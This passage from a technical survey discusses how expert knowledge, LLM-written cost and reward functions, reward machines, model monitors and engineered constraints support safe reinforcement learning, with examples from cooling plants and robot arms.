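A language model can turn a sentence into program code, so an expert could state a constraint in plain English. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to learn from recorded data that contain almost no accidents. Such data are misleading because, if an operator always stops a robot just before it hits something, the records contain states that look safe but would have led to a crash a moment later.

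PROCO gives a language model the meaning of each state variable, a description of the constraint, and an instruction to be stricter than the description. The model then writes a cost function that labels states as safe or unsafe. If the rule is that a robot must stay 30 cm from obstacles, for example, the function might require 50 cm. PROCO checks that the function labels every known unsafe example (there are up to 100) as unsafe, and that the share of the safe records it labels as unsafe lies within a set range. If the function fails either check, the language model receives the results and revises the function. PROCO then simulates what could happen after each recorded state and marks the states from which a violation looks unavoidable.

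Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested the resulting policies on 17 simulated tasks:

| Algorithm | Cost, alone | Cost, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |

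Costs and rewards both fell sharply. Some of the loss in reward was inevitable, since the original policies earned part of their reward by violating the constraint. A task counts as safe here if the cost is at most 1, so a "safe" policy may still commit some violations.

Xue and colleagues compared PROCO with a version of FISOR that had better knowledge because it was trained on a large number of real unsafe examples. In a task where a four-legged robot had to run in a circle without crossing two boundaries, PROCO performed about as well as this version of FISOR and had no violations. Safety was poor when they removed either the instruction to be strict or the checks. Safety also depended on the language model, and DeepSeek R1 did worse than o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

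### Language models that write the reward

Most work in this area uses language models to write rewards. *From Words to Safety* (2025) notes that such methods usually treat safety as one cost among others or leave it out.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, compared such rewards with handwritten ones. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each task and of the available data, and it wrote a function that added intermediate rewards, for instance for picking up a key. In a second version, an agent trained with the function for 500 episodes, an automatic check looked for typical faults, and the language model revised its code up to three times. The table shows how often the agents succeeded at the end of training:

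| Task | No added rewards | First attempt | After revision | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room with lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a key and open a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |

The revised rewards beat the handwritten ones in two of these tasks. In the lava task, which is the closest to a safety problem, the language model's first attempt did considerably worse than adding nothing. After revision, the remaining gap of 10 points is smaller than the spread between training runs.

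A common fault was a reward that the agent could collect without doing the task. In the key-and-door task, one reward function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The language model also made errors in interpreting its data, for example by confusing the numbers for different actions. These errors stopped once the prompt fully described every action and data field.

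Driving rewards written by language models show a similar weakness. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested two methods in which a language model writes reward code and an evolutionary search improves it. It reports collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930 for them, against 0.190 for its own method, in which a model that can interpret images judges the danger from several camera frames. It attributes the difference to fixed code being unable to respond to what the camera shows. Rewards written by experts can fail too, and one handwritten reward in the comparison also led to high collision rates because it put efficiency before safety.

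### Language models that write automata

Rules about sequences need more than a reward for the current state. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a task and gives a reward for each stage. Software can compile many temporal logic formulas into reward machines, and *ARM-FM* (2025) uses language models to write reward machines directly from task descriptions.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works by giving descriptions of 12 tasks to the language model Gemma 4. One task was to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while always avoiding triangles. The model had to choose the basic statements, such as "the agent is at a triangle", and then write the machine. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine behaved exactly like the expert's, and the other six were malformed. When given the expert's basic statements, the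 model got all 120 right.

These figures are far better than those for people writing temporal logic formulas in *Little Tricky Logic*, but the tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Parac and colleagues trained their agents with the expert's machines, so their training results don't show what effect an occasional bad machine would have.

The harder step was connecting the statements to camera images. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. With correct labels for whether the drawer and window were closed, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. When a model predicted those labels from images, the success rate fell to 53%. A shield that relies on predicted labels can let the robot break a safety rule even if the rule itself is correct.

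### Language models as prior policies

A language model can also suggest actions. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, from 2025, splits each decision in two. In this method, the language model assigns probabilities to a few named actions, such as "heat" or "wait", and a learned controller fills in the numbers:

P(action and setting) = P(action, from the language model) · P(setting given the action, learned)

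*LaGO* (2026) observes that fixed priors of this sort speed up learning, but most of them work only with text or a short list of actions. *CAMEL* (2025) has a language model write a rough policy as code, and restricts the agent to similar actions early in training. This helped two simulated walking robots learn from less data, and a poor policy did no significant harm. *PriorZero* (2026) uses a language model only to suggest where a search through possible plans should begin, and evaluates the plans with a learned model of the environment.

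These methods aim to speed up learning, and the features that make them robust to bad advice also limit their use for safety. Because the agent can overrule a prior that is wrong about reward, it can also overrule a correct warning about danger. Giving a dangerous action a low probability doesn't rule it out either. If the language model gives the action a probability of 2% at every step, the agent will take it about 20 times in 1,000 steps.

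### Is checking easier than writing?

Language models can now write rewards very cheaply. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) puts the cost of a single GPT-4 request at 1 to 10 cents. It also warns that these rewards can be plausible but unsafe, and recommends testing them in simulation, having a second language model or a formal verifier check them, and requiring human approval where safety is critical. The expert would then check knowledge instead of writing it.

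Some of this checking is easy to automate. All six faulty machines in the test by Parac and colleagues were malformed, which software can detect without any information about what the expert wanted. But Parac and colleagues established that the other 114 were right by comparing them with machines an expert had already written. Someone using a language model to avoid writing machines by hand would have nothing to compare with.

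The checks in PROCO require examples of unsafe states, which an expert may find easier to provide than a formula, but 100 examples cannot cover every danger. Suppose a cost function overlooks one kind of accident that accounts for 1% of all unsafe states. If the 100 examples are a random sample of unsafe states, there is a 37% chance that none shows this kind of accident and the function passes the checks.

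Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that an expert's list of likely mistakes helps more than repeated attempts. When the language model's only feedback was how well its reward had worked, the agent succeeded at the corridor task 11.5% of the time. Adding a fixed list of common faults raised this to 70.7%. With an automatic diagnosis as well, success was 86.7%, though this further increase could be due to chance. The diagnosis also raised false alarms. In a small test on the same task, success rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched off the part that looks for rewards the agent can exploit.

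None of these checks relied on a person reading the code, and Siu and colleagues found that people do poorly at reading finished rules. People do better with single situations, so an expert would probably contribute more by labelling examples than by approving code. But examples are not enough to check a reward function, because its faults may appear only once an agent has learned to exploit them. Wang and colleagues needed up to 1,500 episodes of trial and error per reward function, which is harmless in a grid world but would itself require safe exploration on a real machine.

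## What happens when the supplied knowledge is wrong?

No check catches every mistake, so some agents will start learning with false knowledge. How much harm this does depends largely on the direction of the mistake. Take the heater equation again, with a = 1 and a room at 22 °C that must not exceed 25 °C. The expert supplies an upper limit on b, the heater's strength, and the agent uses the strongest setting this limit allows. The true b is 2:

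| Expert's upper limit on b | Strongest setting the agent certifies | Highest temperature the agent calculates | Actual expected temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 25 °C | 22.06 °C |
| 4 | 0.75 | 25 °C | 23.5 °C |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25 °C | 25 °C |
| 1 | 3 | 25 °C | 28 °C |

With a limit of 100, which is true but weak, the agent stays safe but achieves almost nothing, and an engineer will soon notice. With a limit of 1, which is false, the agent overheats the room on its first step. The engineer gets no warning from its output, because the agent's own calculation gives 25 °C in every row. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments with the RKHS norm, overstated norms likewise stopped many runs, and understated ones caused violations.

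Each measurement narrows a range that is too wide. But if the range excludes the true value, an algorithm that searches only within it will settle on b = 1, the closest value it can consider, however many measurements point to 2. Engineers may even be tempted to make this more dangerous mistake, because when an agent doesn't move, they have a reason to narrow the range until it does.

### Why zero differs from very unlikely

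Suppose a heater valve either works or sticks. In a harmless test at low power, the room warms up surprisingly fast 1% of the time if the valve works and 50% of the time if it sticks. After one such surprise, Bayes' rule gives

P(sticks | surprise) = 0.5 · P(sticks) / (0.5 · P(sticks) + 0.01 · P(works))

Each further surprise multiplies the odds that the valve sticks by 50:

| Initial probability that the valve sticks | After 1 surprise | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
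|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 71% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.25% | 11% | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an expert is a thousand times too confident that a valve won't stick, the algorithm needs about two more surprising observations to discover that it does. But if the expert rules out sticking entirely, the algorithm can never discover it, because no amount of data can raise a prior probability of zero. A hard bound such as "b is at most 2" has the same effect, because it gives every larger value of b a probability of zero.

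The exception is an observation that is impossible under every remaining hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0, which a program can treat as an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that raises an alarm as soon as such an observation occurs. But if the noise follows a bell curve, no measurement is impossible, and the error can go unnoticed unless something else checks the model.

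### Supplying several constraints

An expert who is unsure of one constraint can supply several. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that identifies which of them help. Each constraint limits the actions a policy may take in each state. For example, a tutoring program might not be allowed to set exercises whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered, but experts may disagree about what the prerequisites are.

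The algorithm creates one learner for each constraint, and the expert can include one learner with no constraint. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks the learner with the highest score, which is the learner's average reward plus a bonus for having run rarely.
2. That learner acts for one episode. The other learners also train on the resulting data, as far as their own constraints permit.
3. It drops the learner if the learner's value estimates have barely changed over its last 20 episodes, another learner earns more on average, and a less restrictive learner remains.

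When a constraint is dropped, a less restrictive learner must remain, and it can still find every policy that the dropped learner could have found.

The bonus alone would be slow to rule out bad constraints. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, a learner's bonus is √(ln h / n) after h episodes, n of which used that learner. After 100 episodes, a learner that averaged 0.6 over 50 episodes has a score (average plus bonus) of 0.90, and one that averaged 0.3 over 10 episodes has a score of 0.98, so the worse learner runs next.

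Mu and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. The last two columns show how many times as many episodes the alternatives needed to reach 90% of the best reward:

| Task | Constraints supplied | Learning without constraints | Choosing among constraints without dropping any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra exercises | 13 versions of the prerequisites | over 20 | 3.0 |
| Film recommendations | 12 rules about variety | 1.5 | 1.0 |
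| HIV treatment | 7, based on the best policies for other patient groups | 5.5 | 27 |
| Moon landing | 10, based on policies of imitation pilots | 2.7 | 5.2 |

In the HIV task, every constraint excluded the best policy. The constraints still helped the algorithm avoid a long initial period of poor results, and it then dropped those that limited its performance. An agent that always obeyed the strictest set of algebra prerequisites also learned quickly, but its reward levelled off far below the best.

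Mu and colleagues distinguish their constraints from safety constraints. A rule that keeps a boiler below 80% power may prevent an explosion, but it lowers the reward on every day when no explosion would have happened, so the algorithm would drop it as a bad constraint. The method therefore suits advice about how to do a task well, and something else has to enforce the safety constraints.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

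An expert can also give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that indicates how promising the state is. Simply adding Φ(s) to the reward can change the task, as with the robot that earned more by waiting next to its goal than by reaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoid this by adding the change in potential from state s to the next state s':

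γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight of a reward one step later. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and all later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, if Φ is bounded and is zero wherever an episode ends. Every policy starting from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if Φ is completely wrong.

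Suppose a robot at A can reach its goal through B or C, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A has a potential of 4 and the goal has a potential of 0, but the expert wrongly gives B a potential of 10 and C a potential of 0. Going through B adds 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 to the discounted return on the first step and 0.9 × (0 − 10) = −9 on the second. Going through C adds −4 and then 0. Both routes add −4 in total.

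*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them, can make the agent learn a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A bad potential can still slow learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial Q-value for every action in state s. If these values start too low in a task with a goal, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

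*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) proves a limit on how much a bad shaping potential can worsen the regret bound of UCRL2, a standard exploration algorithm. The bound depends on how much reward the agent may have to give up to get from one state to another. In a large class of environments, shaping can at most double or halve this quantity, so even a very good potential can't improve the bound much. Dai notes that the effect may be larger for other algorithms.

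Wiewiora's result also explains why shaping doesn't make exploration safe. Suppose an agent stands at the edge of a pit it could never leave, and the expert gives the edge a potential of 10 and the pit −100. This has the same effect as raising the agent's initial estimates for stepping back and stepping in by 10 points each, so the agent is no less likely to step in. With a discount factor of 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 × (−100) − 10 = −100 only after the agent falls. Each further step in the pit then adds 10 points, so in the long run shaping doesn't make falling any worse relative to stepping back. For the same reason, if the original reward favours a dangerous shortcut, no potential can make the detour the better policy.

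### Discarding models that observations refute

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Fulton and Platzer, deals with wrong models by starting with several, each with its own control program and safety proof. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every model. After each step, monitors derived from the proofs compare the outcome with each model, and the algorithm discards any that don't fit. In a more active version, the agent favors actions that will rule out a model.

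Suppose three heater models all use a = 0.9 but set b to 0.5, 1 and 2. At 22 °C, the model with b = 2 limits the agent to u = 1.6. The agent tries u = 0.5, for which the models predict 22.05, 22.3 and 22.8 °C. If the room reaches 22.3 °C and there is no noise, only the model with b = 1 remains. The agent may now use u up to 2.9, about twice the 1.5 that all three models would have allowed at this temperature.

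To refute a model safely, the agent needs an action that is safe under all remaining models but for which they predict different outcomes. If every wrong model has such an action in every state, Fulton and Platzer prove that the active version eventually discards all of them. If two models differ only for actions that one of them forbids, the agent can't find out which is right. It then has to obey both, which is safe but reduces its reward.

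The safety proof assumes that one of the models is correct. If the true b is 3, the room reaches 23.3 °C in the test above and the algorithm discards all three models. As written, the algorithm permits any action that no remaining model forbids, so it then permits every action. It could instead treat having no models left as a warning.

In simulations of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the authors' earlier single-model method, and it earned more reward. The experiment used models that allowed for such a factor, so it doesn't show what happens when the designers haven't anticipated it at all.

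*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* replaces the list of models with ranges for unknown parameters, which shrink as data come in. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the brakes can command 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the train can slow down by at least 0.4 m/s² and stop from 20 m/s within 500 metres. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.05, that distance falls to 267 metres. The proof ensures that tighter ranges never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, but it relies on the expert's formula and noise level. If wet rails make the relationship nonlinear, more data can lead the shield to allow unsafe actions.

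### How quickly can a monitor notice a wrong model?

A monitor can test whether any of the supplied models fits the real system. Control engineers call a poor fit model-plant mismatch, and *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning researchers call it the sim-to-real gap. When outcomes are random, the monitor has to distinguish a wrong model from bad luck, which Kurečka and colleagues do by betting against the model.

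In their example, a robot tries to step to the right. The model gives a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85, but a wind that the model leaves out raises it to 0.95. The monitor starts with 1 unit of play money. Each success multiplies the money by 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. If the model is right, the expected factor is at most

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

so the monitor can't expect to gain. With the wind, its money grows by about 4.6% per step and reaches 20 units after about 67 steps, which triggers the alarm. If the model is right, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20, however long the robot runs.

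The monitor has to learn good bets, and it learns faster if it knows where to look. On a line of 13 squares, with a robot that mostly walked left, the average times to an alarm were:

| What the monitor uses | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind (for comparison only) | 130 |
| The robot's position before and after each step | 350 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
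| Separate statistics for every square and action | 2,100 |

An expert who suspects that errors will depend on position can therefore speed up detection without knowing what the error is. The monitor that used only the model's probabilities, based on the method from *Alignment Monitoring*, could not detect the wind at all when the robot walked left and right equally often, because the errors in the two directions cancelled out.

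Kurečka and colleagues tested monitors on 925 combinations of environment, error and model. False alarms stayed below 5% whenever the model was right. To measure missed errors, they counted only runs in which a monitor with access to the truth raised an alarm within 10,000 steps. Their general-purpose monitor missed the error in 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier designs.

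Small errors are harder to detect. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors of a function that, like a Lyapunov function, should fall on average if the system behaves as the proof assumes. When a controller lost 20% of its strength, all three monitors detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. When it lost 5%, they detected it in only 12 to 19 runs, although at every step the system violated the requirement that the function fall on average.

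A monitor can reliably detect an error but still do so too late to prevent damage. In a simulated building with a heating loss of 12%, only the monitor that gave more weight to data from similar states raised an alarm. It did so in every run, after a median of 732 observations. With a loss of 8%, it needed 3,043. If such a fault carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of damage per observation, the chance of damage would be 52% within 732 observations and 95% within 3,043.

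### What should happen after an alarm?

According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a large prediction error can come from a wrong model, a changed environment, a broken sensor or an attack, so the error alone doesn't identify the cause. The survey therefore recommends that designers link each warning signal to a response, such as slowing down, replanning, switching to a backup or stopping. The backup should not depend on the assumption that has just failed.

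In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the expert's specification. One of their examples is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The expert assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

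The system pauses the agent as soon as it detects such a violation, and then repairs the specification:

1. It weakens the assumption just enough to allow what has happened.
2. It checks whether the pump can still obey all the rules under the weaker assumption.
3. If not, it also weakens the rules. Here, the pump must run at high water only if there is no methane.
4. It computes a new shield.

In their second example, the game *Seaquest*, the expert assumes that a submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, it used two once its oxygen was low. The table shows how often agents satisfied the repaired rules:

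| Shield | Mine pump, training | Mine pump, test | *Seaquest*, training | *Seaquest*, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with the false assumption | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect record in training was no warning of the failure, because the assumption was true there. The 100% after repair is also measured against weaker rules. The rules now allow the mine to flood while methane is present, and Georgescu and colleagues had to add the assumption that the methane will repeatedly clear for long enough to pump. A person should probably decide whether flooding is the lesser danger, but the system makes that choice automatically. It does state the changed rules in a readable form.

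### Which errors show up before they do harm?

An agent can discover an error safely only if the error has visible effects in situations that are still safe:

| What is wrong | First sign | Can the agent notice in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The heater is too strong at every setting | A weak setting warms the room too much | Yes, if it starts with weak settings |
| Oxygen runs out faster at low levels | Two units disappear in one step | Yes, if enough oxygen is left to surface |
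| A controller is slightly weaker than assumed | Averages drift slowly | Often not |
| The heater's output jumps above 80% power | The first run above 80% | No |
| The safety constraint leaves out a hazard | No prediction fails | No |

Whether the agent notices a false assumption in time can depend on how it explores. SafeOpt's early tests tend to lie on the border of its safe set, where a false assumption can do damage immediately. An agent that takes smaller steps learns more slowly but can catch errors that grow with the size of the action. Small steps don't help against a sudden jump at 80% power, because all the data from below that level fit the wrong model perfectly.

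Errors that show up only through harm may be tolerable if somebody can repair the damage, but not if the first mistake destroys a robot. Dai studies agents that can call for a reset when they are stuck, for example by having an operator clear a robot's workspace, and counts each reset against the agent. In his simulations, the number of resets levelled off as the agents learned. His algorithm Reset-UCRL, which was given the exact effect of a reset in advance, needed fewer resets and earned more reward than the versions without this knowledge.

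The hardest error for an algorithm to detect is the omission of a hazard from the safety constraint. A monitor compares predictions with observations, and the two can agree even while the agent does something nobody thought to forbid. Berkenkamp's drone crashed because of such an omission, and mentors can miss hazards too.

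## What knowledge have engineers supplied to real systems?

People who have run a machine for years can still struggle to list everything it must not do. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems, had this problem when they let a learning agent control the cooling of two large sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes what they asked the sites' managers for and what went wrong with the answers.

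### Cooling two sites

One site was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both used chillers, which cool water that then cools the indoor air. Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, to use as little energy as possible. The team had no accurate simulator, so the agent had to learn from the real equipment.

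The developers, Trane and the facility managers supplied several kinds of knowledge:

- They wrote 59 constraints on the agent's actions, such as an upper limit on a chiller's temperature setting. The agent could check these before acting, so it never broke them.
- They wrote 24 constraints on later sensor readings, which the agent could only try to predict.
- They set rules for how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the agent's model looked only 15 minutes ahead.
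- They kept the existing controller, which followed handwritten rules, as the fallback policy. It took over if the agent broke a constraint by too much or found no permitted action, and operators could switch back to it at any time.
- They listed a few dozen facts about how the plant should respond, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. The developers tested each new version of the agent's model against this list before using it.

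For the constraints on sensor readings, ten neural networks predicted the highest (or lowest) reading over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, the agent kept an action only if the average prediction plus one standard deviation was within the limit. This is the same kind of test as SafeOpt's, with β = 1.

Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager can easily tell whether a situation breaks a constraint, but has great difficulty listing all the constraints in advance. The same gap appeared in the tests of temporal logic. The managers had never had to express their knowledge so rigorously. One constraint nested minimums and maximums of six quantities, some sensor readings and others values the managers had picked and might change. The developers also found it very hard to get anyone to put a number on how bad a violation would be.

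Several of the rules were wrong. Some combinations of rules left the agent with no permitted action. Other rules forbade the agent from doing sensible things that the old controller did. Some limits were so tight that both the agent and the old controller broke them. The developers and Trane corrected these rules one by one.

All of these rules were too strict. As with the heater, people quickly notice when an agent can do almost nothing. Missing rules are harder to notice, so the managers may also have left some out.

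The old controller's records covered less than a year and were also of limited use for training. That controller always took the same action in the same situation, so a model trained on its data learned to ignore the actions and predict from the state alone. The developers eventually trained only on data that the agent had produced, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Years of safe operation can therefore show that a fallback policy works but provide little evidence about other policies.

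The agent and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the other site. It satisfied the constraints on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. That is reasonable for these constraints because the managers tolerated small violations, but it would not be enough where a violation could make a boiler explode.

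*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the project as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues say that wider use would require cutting the engineering work per building substantially. But a checklist of faulty sensors and mismatched units from the first site made the second much quicker to prepare.

### Templates for a robot arm

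Researchers who build a robot can write its constraints themselves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Padalkar, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, uses shared control templates, which a robotics group had developed to help people with disabilities steer a robot arm on a wheelchair. The user gives three simple signals, and the template turns them into a complete movement of the robot's hand within safe limits. In the thesis, a learning agent gives these signals instead of the user.

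A template divides a task into phases. The one for pouring a drink from a thermos flask into a mug has three:

| Phase | What the agent controls | What the template fixes | How the template measures progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Movement in three directions | The flask doesn't tilt and stays above the table | Distance between flask and mug |
| Tilt | Movement in three directions | The tilt depends on the distance to the mug | Distance between flask and mug |
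| Pour | Height and tilt | The flask doesn't move sideways and stays above the mug | Angle of the flask |

The measure of progress also provides a reward, because the agent earns points whenever it gets closer to the next phase.

In simulation, an agent with a handwritten reward but no template needed about 1,200 episodes to learn the task, and in a typical training session it collided in 20% of episodes. With the template, the same algorithm needed about 250 episodes and hardly ever collided. A real arm then learned to pour two ping-pong balls, used in place of liquid, in about 65 episodes, or 16 minutes excluding scene resets. Padalkar repeated this five times without a collision. That makes at least 325 episodes, but even if the true risk were 0.9% per episode, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in that many.

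In a second task, the arm had to press a clamp with five pegs into holes in a table. The template kept the clamp inside a narrow box above the holes, 0.8 cm wide and 10 cm high. Nobody could say in advance how hard the arm should press, so the agent had to learn this from a penalty for large forces. It learned the task in about 70 episodes. Without the penalty it learned just as fast, but then kept trying larger forces and began to fail again.

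Padalkar concedes that designing a template can be "cumbersome", especially for a new task, but argues that designing a good reward takes as much work. The handwritten reward for pouring needed the same phases and thresholds as the template, and an agent that learns constraints from a reward has to break them first. The argument is convincing for pouring and inserting, which use objects made for a known purpose. Padalkar doesn't recommend templates for juggling or walking. The 16 minutes don't include the time spent designing the pouring template, which already existed from the wheelchair project.

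A later method in the thesis replaces part of the design work with demonstrations. A person guides the arm by hand several times while it plugs in and locks a cable connector. Copying these movements failed because the demonstrations did not capture how the parts push against each other. The agent therefore learns corrections to the movements, scaled by how much the demonstrations varied at each point. If they differ by 2 cm on the way to the socket but by only 1 mm at the socket, the same exploratory action moves the arm much further on the way. Engineers can still add fixed limits on the arm's position. The agent learned the task in 45 episodes on average.

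This way of reading demonstrations assumes that people move consistently where precision matters. A person who always takes the same route out of habit also produces consistent demonstrations, so the agent explores less there than it safely could.

### Simulators and recorded demonstrations

Engineers can avoid writing most constraints if they train a policy in a simulator and let it continue learning on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 such training runs on three robots: an arm that picked up a cube, a four-legged robot that followed steering commands, and a small race car that had to park.

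All three policies worked in simulation and got worse on the real robots. The arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, because the simulator misjudged the contact between gripper and cube and its images differed from the real camera's. The car overshot its parking space because tyre friction and drifting are difficult to model. (The researchers had deliberately trained the walking robot on a narrow range of speeds to leave it something to learn.)

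The number of simulated variants also mattered. Policies for the walking robot scored about equally well in simulation whether they had trained on 128 or 8,192 random variants of the robot, but on the real robot, the policy trained on 128 variants was less stable and earned much less reward. A simulator is therefore more useful for defining a wide class of problems than for providing a single nominal model, and a good score in simulation doesn't show that the class is wide enough.

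Further training could destroy what the policy had learned. The agent's Q-values (its estimates of future reward) came from the simulator and were partly wrong on the real robot. The policy shifted towards actions with overestimated values, which took the robot into less familiar states, where the estimates were worse. As and colleagues reduced this problem by updating the policy only once for every 20 updates of the Q-values, and in smaller steps. For example, if each update removes a tenth of the error in the Q-values, 90% of the error remains after one update but 12% after 20. Without this change, further training did not improve the policy on any of the three robots.

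It also helped to keep some data from the simulator at first, or to collect several episodes with the unchanged policy before any learning. With these measures, the arm picked up the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training. People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe, so the study shows that simulators can supply useful skills, but not that they can replace a safety constraint. In its hardware tests, SOOPER kept the simulator-trained policy unchanged as a fallback, which protects the policy from this kind of forgetting.

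Other recent projects start from demonstrations. *RL-100* (2025) reports an average of 115 demonstrations per task for robot arms, which took about 1.8 hours to collect. The robots then practised for about 12 hours per task. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) used 100 demonstrations per task. For placing an orange, collecting them took an hour and the robot then learned for 3.5 hours. For inserting banknotes, collection took 2.5 hours and learning took 12.5 hours.

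People sometimes have to keep helping a robot after the first demonstrations. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), people gave 200 demonstrations per task and then, in about half of the robot's failed attempts, took over to finish the task themselves. The best success rates were 92% for the pencil pouch task, 88% for the paper bag task and 38% for the snack bag task. The number of demonstrations needed can therefore differ greatly between tasks that sound similar.

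### Which knowledge protected a fragile robot?

These projects used different machines, so their results don't show which kind of knowledge prevents the most damage. *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* (Koryakovskiy, 2018), a doctoral thesis from Delft, compared several kinds, mainly on Leo, a small two-legged robot attached to a boom that stops it from falling sideways. If Leo learns to walk without starting from a preprogrammed controller, its gearboxes last only about five minutes. Replacing a gearbox means taking the leg apart and recalibrating a sensor.

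| Knowledge supplied | How the learner used it | Effect on damage |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assumptions about what wears out gears | It explored with smoother movements | Fewer falls or less gear wear, but not both |
| A curriculum, meaning an order of tasks | It learned to balance before it learned to walk | About 29% fewer falls |
| An approximate model | It learned the difference between model and robot | Less time on the robot, but no barrier against dangerous actions |
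| An approximate model with a nominal controller | It corrected a controller that planned with the model and the constraints | No falls and little risky exploration |

The results in the first two rows come from simulations of Leo and show how a plausible assumption can backfire. Sudden changes in motor force wear out the gears, so one exploration method allowed only actions close to the previous one. This reduced the wear, but Leo could no longer react quickly enough and fell more often.

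The curriculum required more knowledge than its one-line description includes. Leo did best when it practiced balancing for 50,000 steps before first trying to walk. Koryakovskiy found that number by trying many others in simulation. Too little balancing caused more falls than too much. The same approach did not significantly reduce falls for one of three other simulated robots, probably because of that robot's light upper body and foot shape. When Koryakovskiy made Leo's torso at least 40% heavier, the curriculum still prevented falls, but an agent that went straight to walking earned more reward.

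The combination in the last row was the safest, and Koryakovskiy also tested it on the real Leo. The controller could not do the task on its own because its model was too inaccurate, but it kept the learner away from dangerous states while the learner corrected the controller's errors. Learning took a long time but put less strain on the robot, contrary to the common belief that the fastest learner does the least damage.

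However, this method also requires the most from the expert, who has to supply equations of motion, an objective and constraints that are all twice differentiable. This makes it hard to apply to walking, where forces change abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. Even adding a standard friction model made the controller's calculations unstable. The most protective kind of knowledge was therefore hardest to supply for the movements that damage the robot most. The method also has no formal safety guarantee.

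### What published projects leave out

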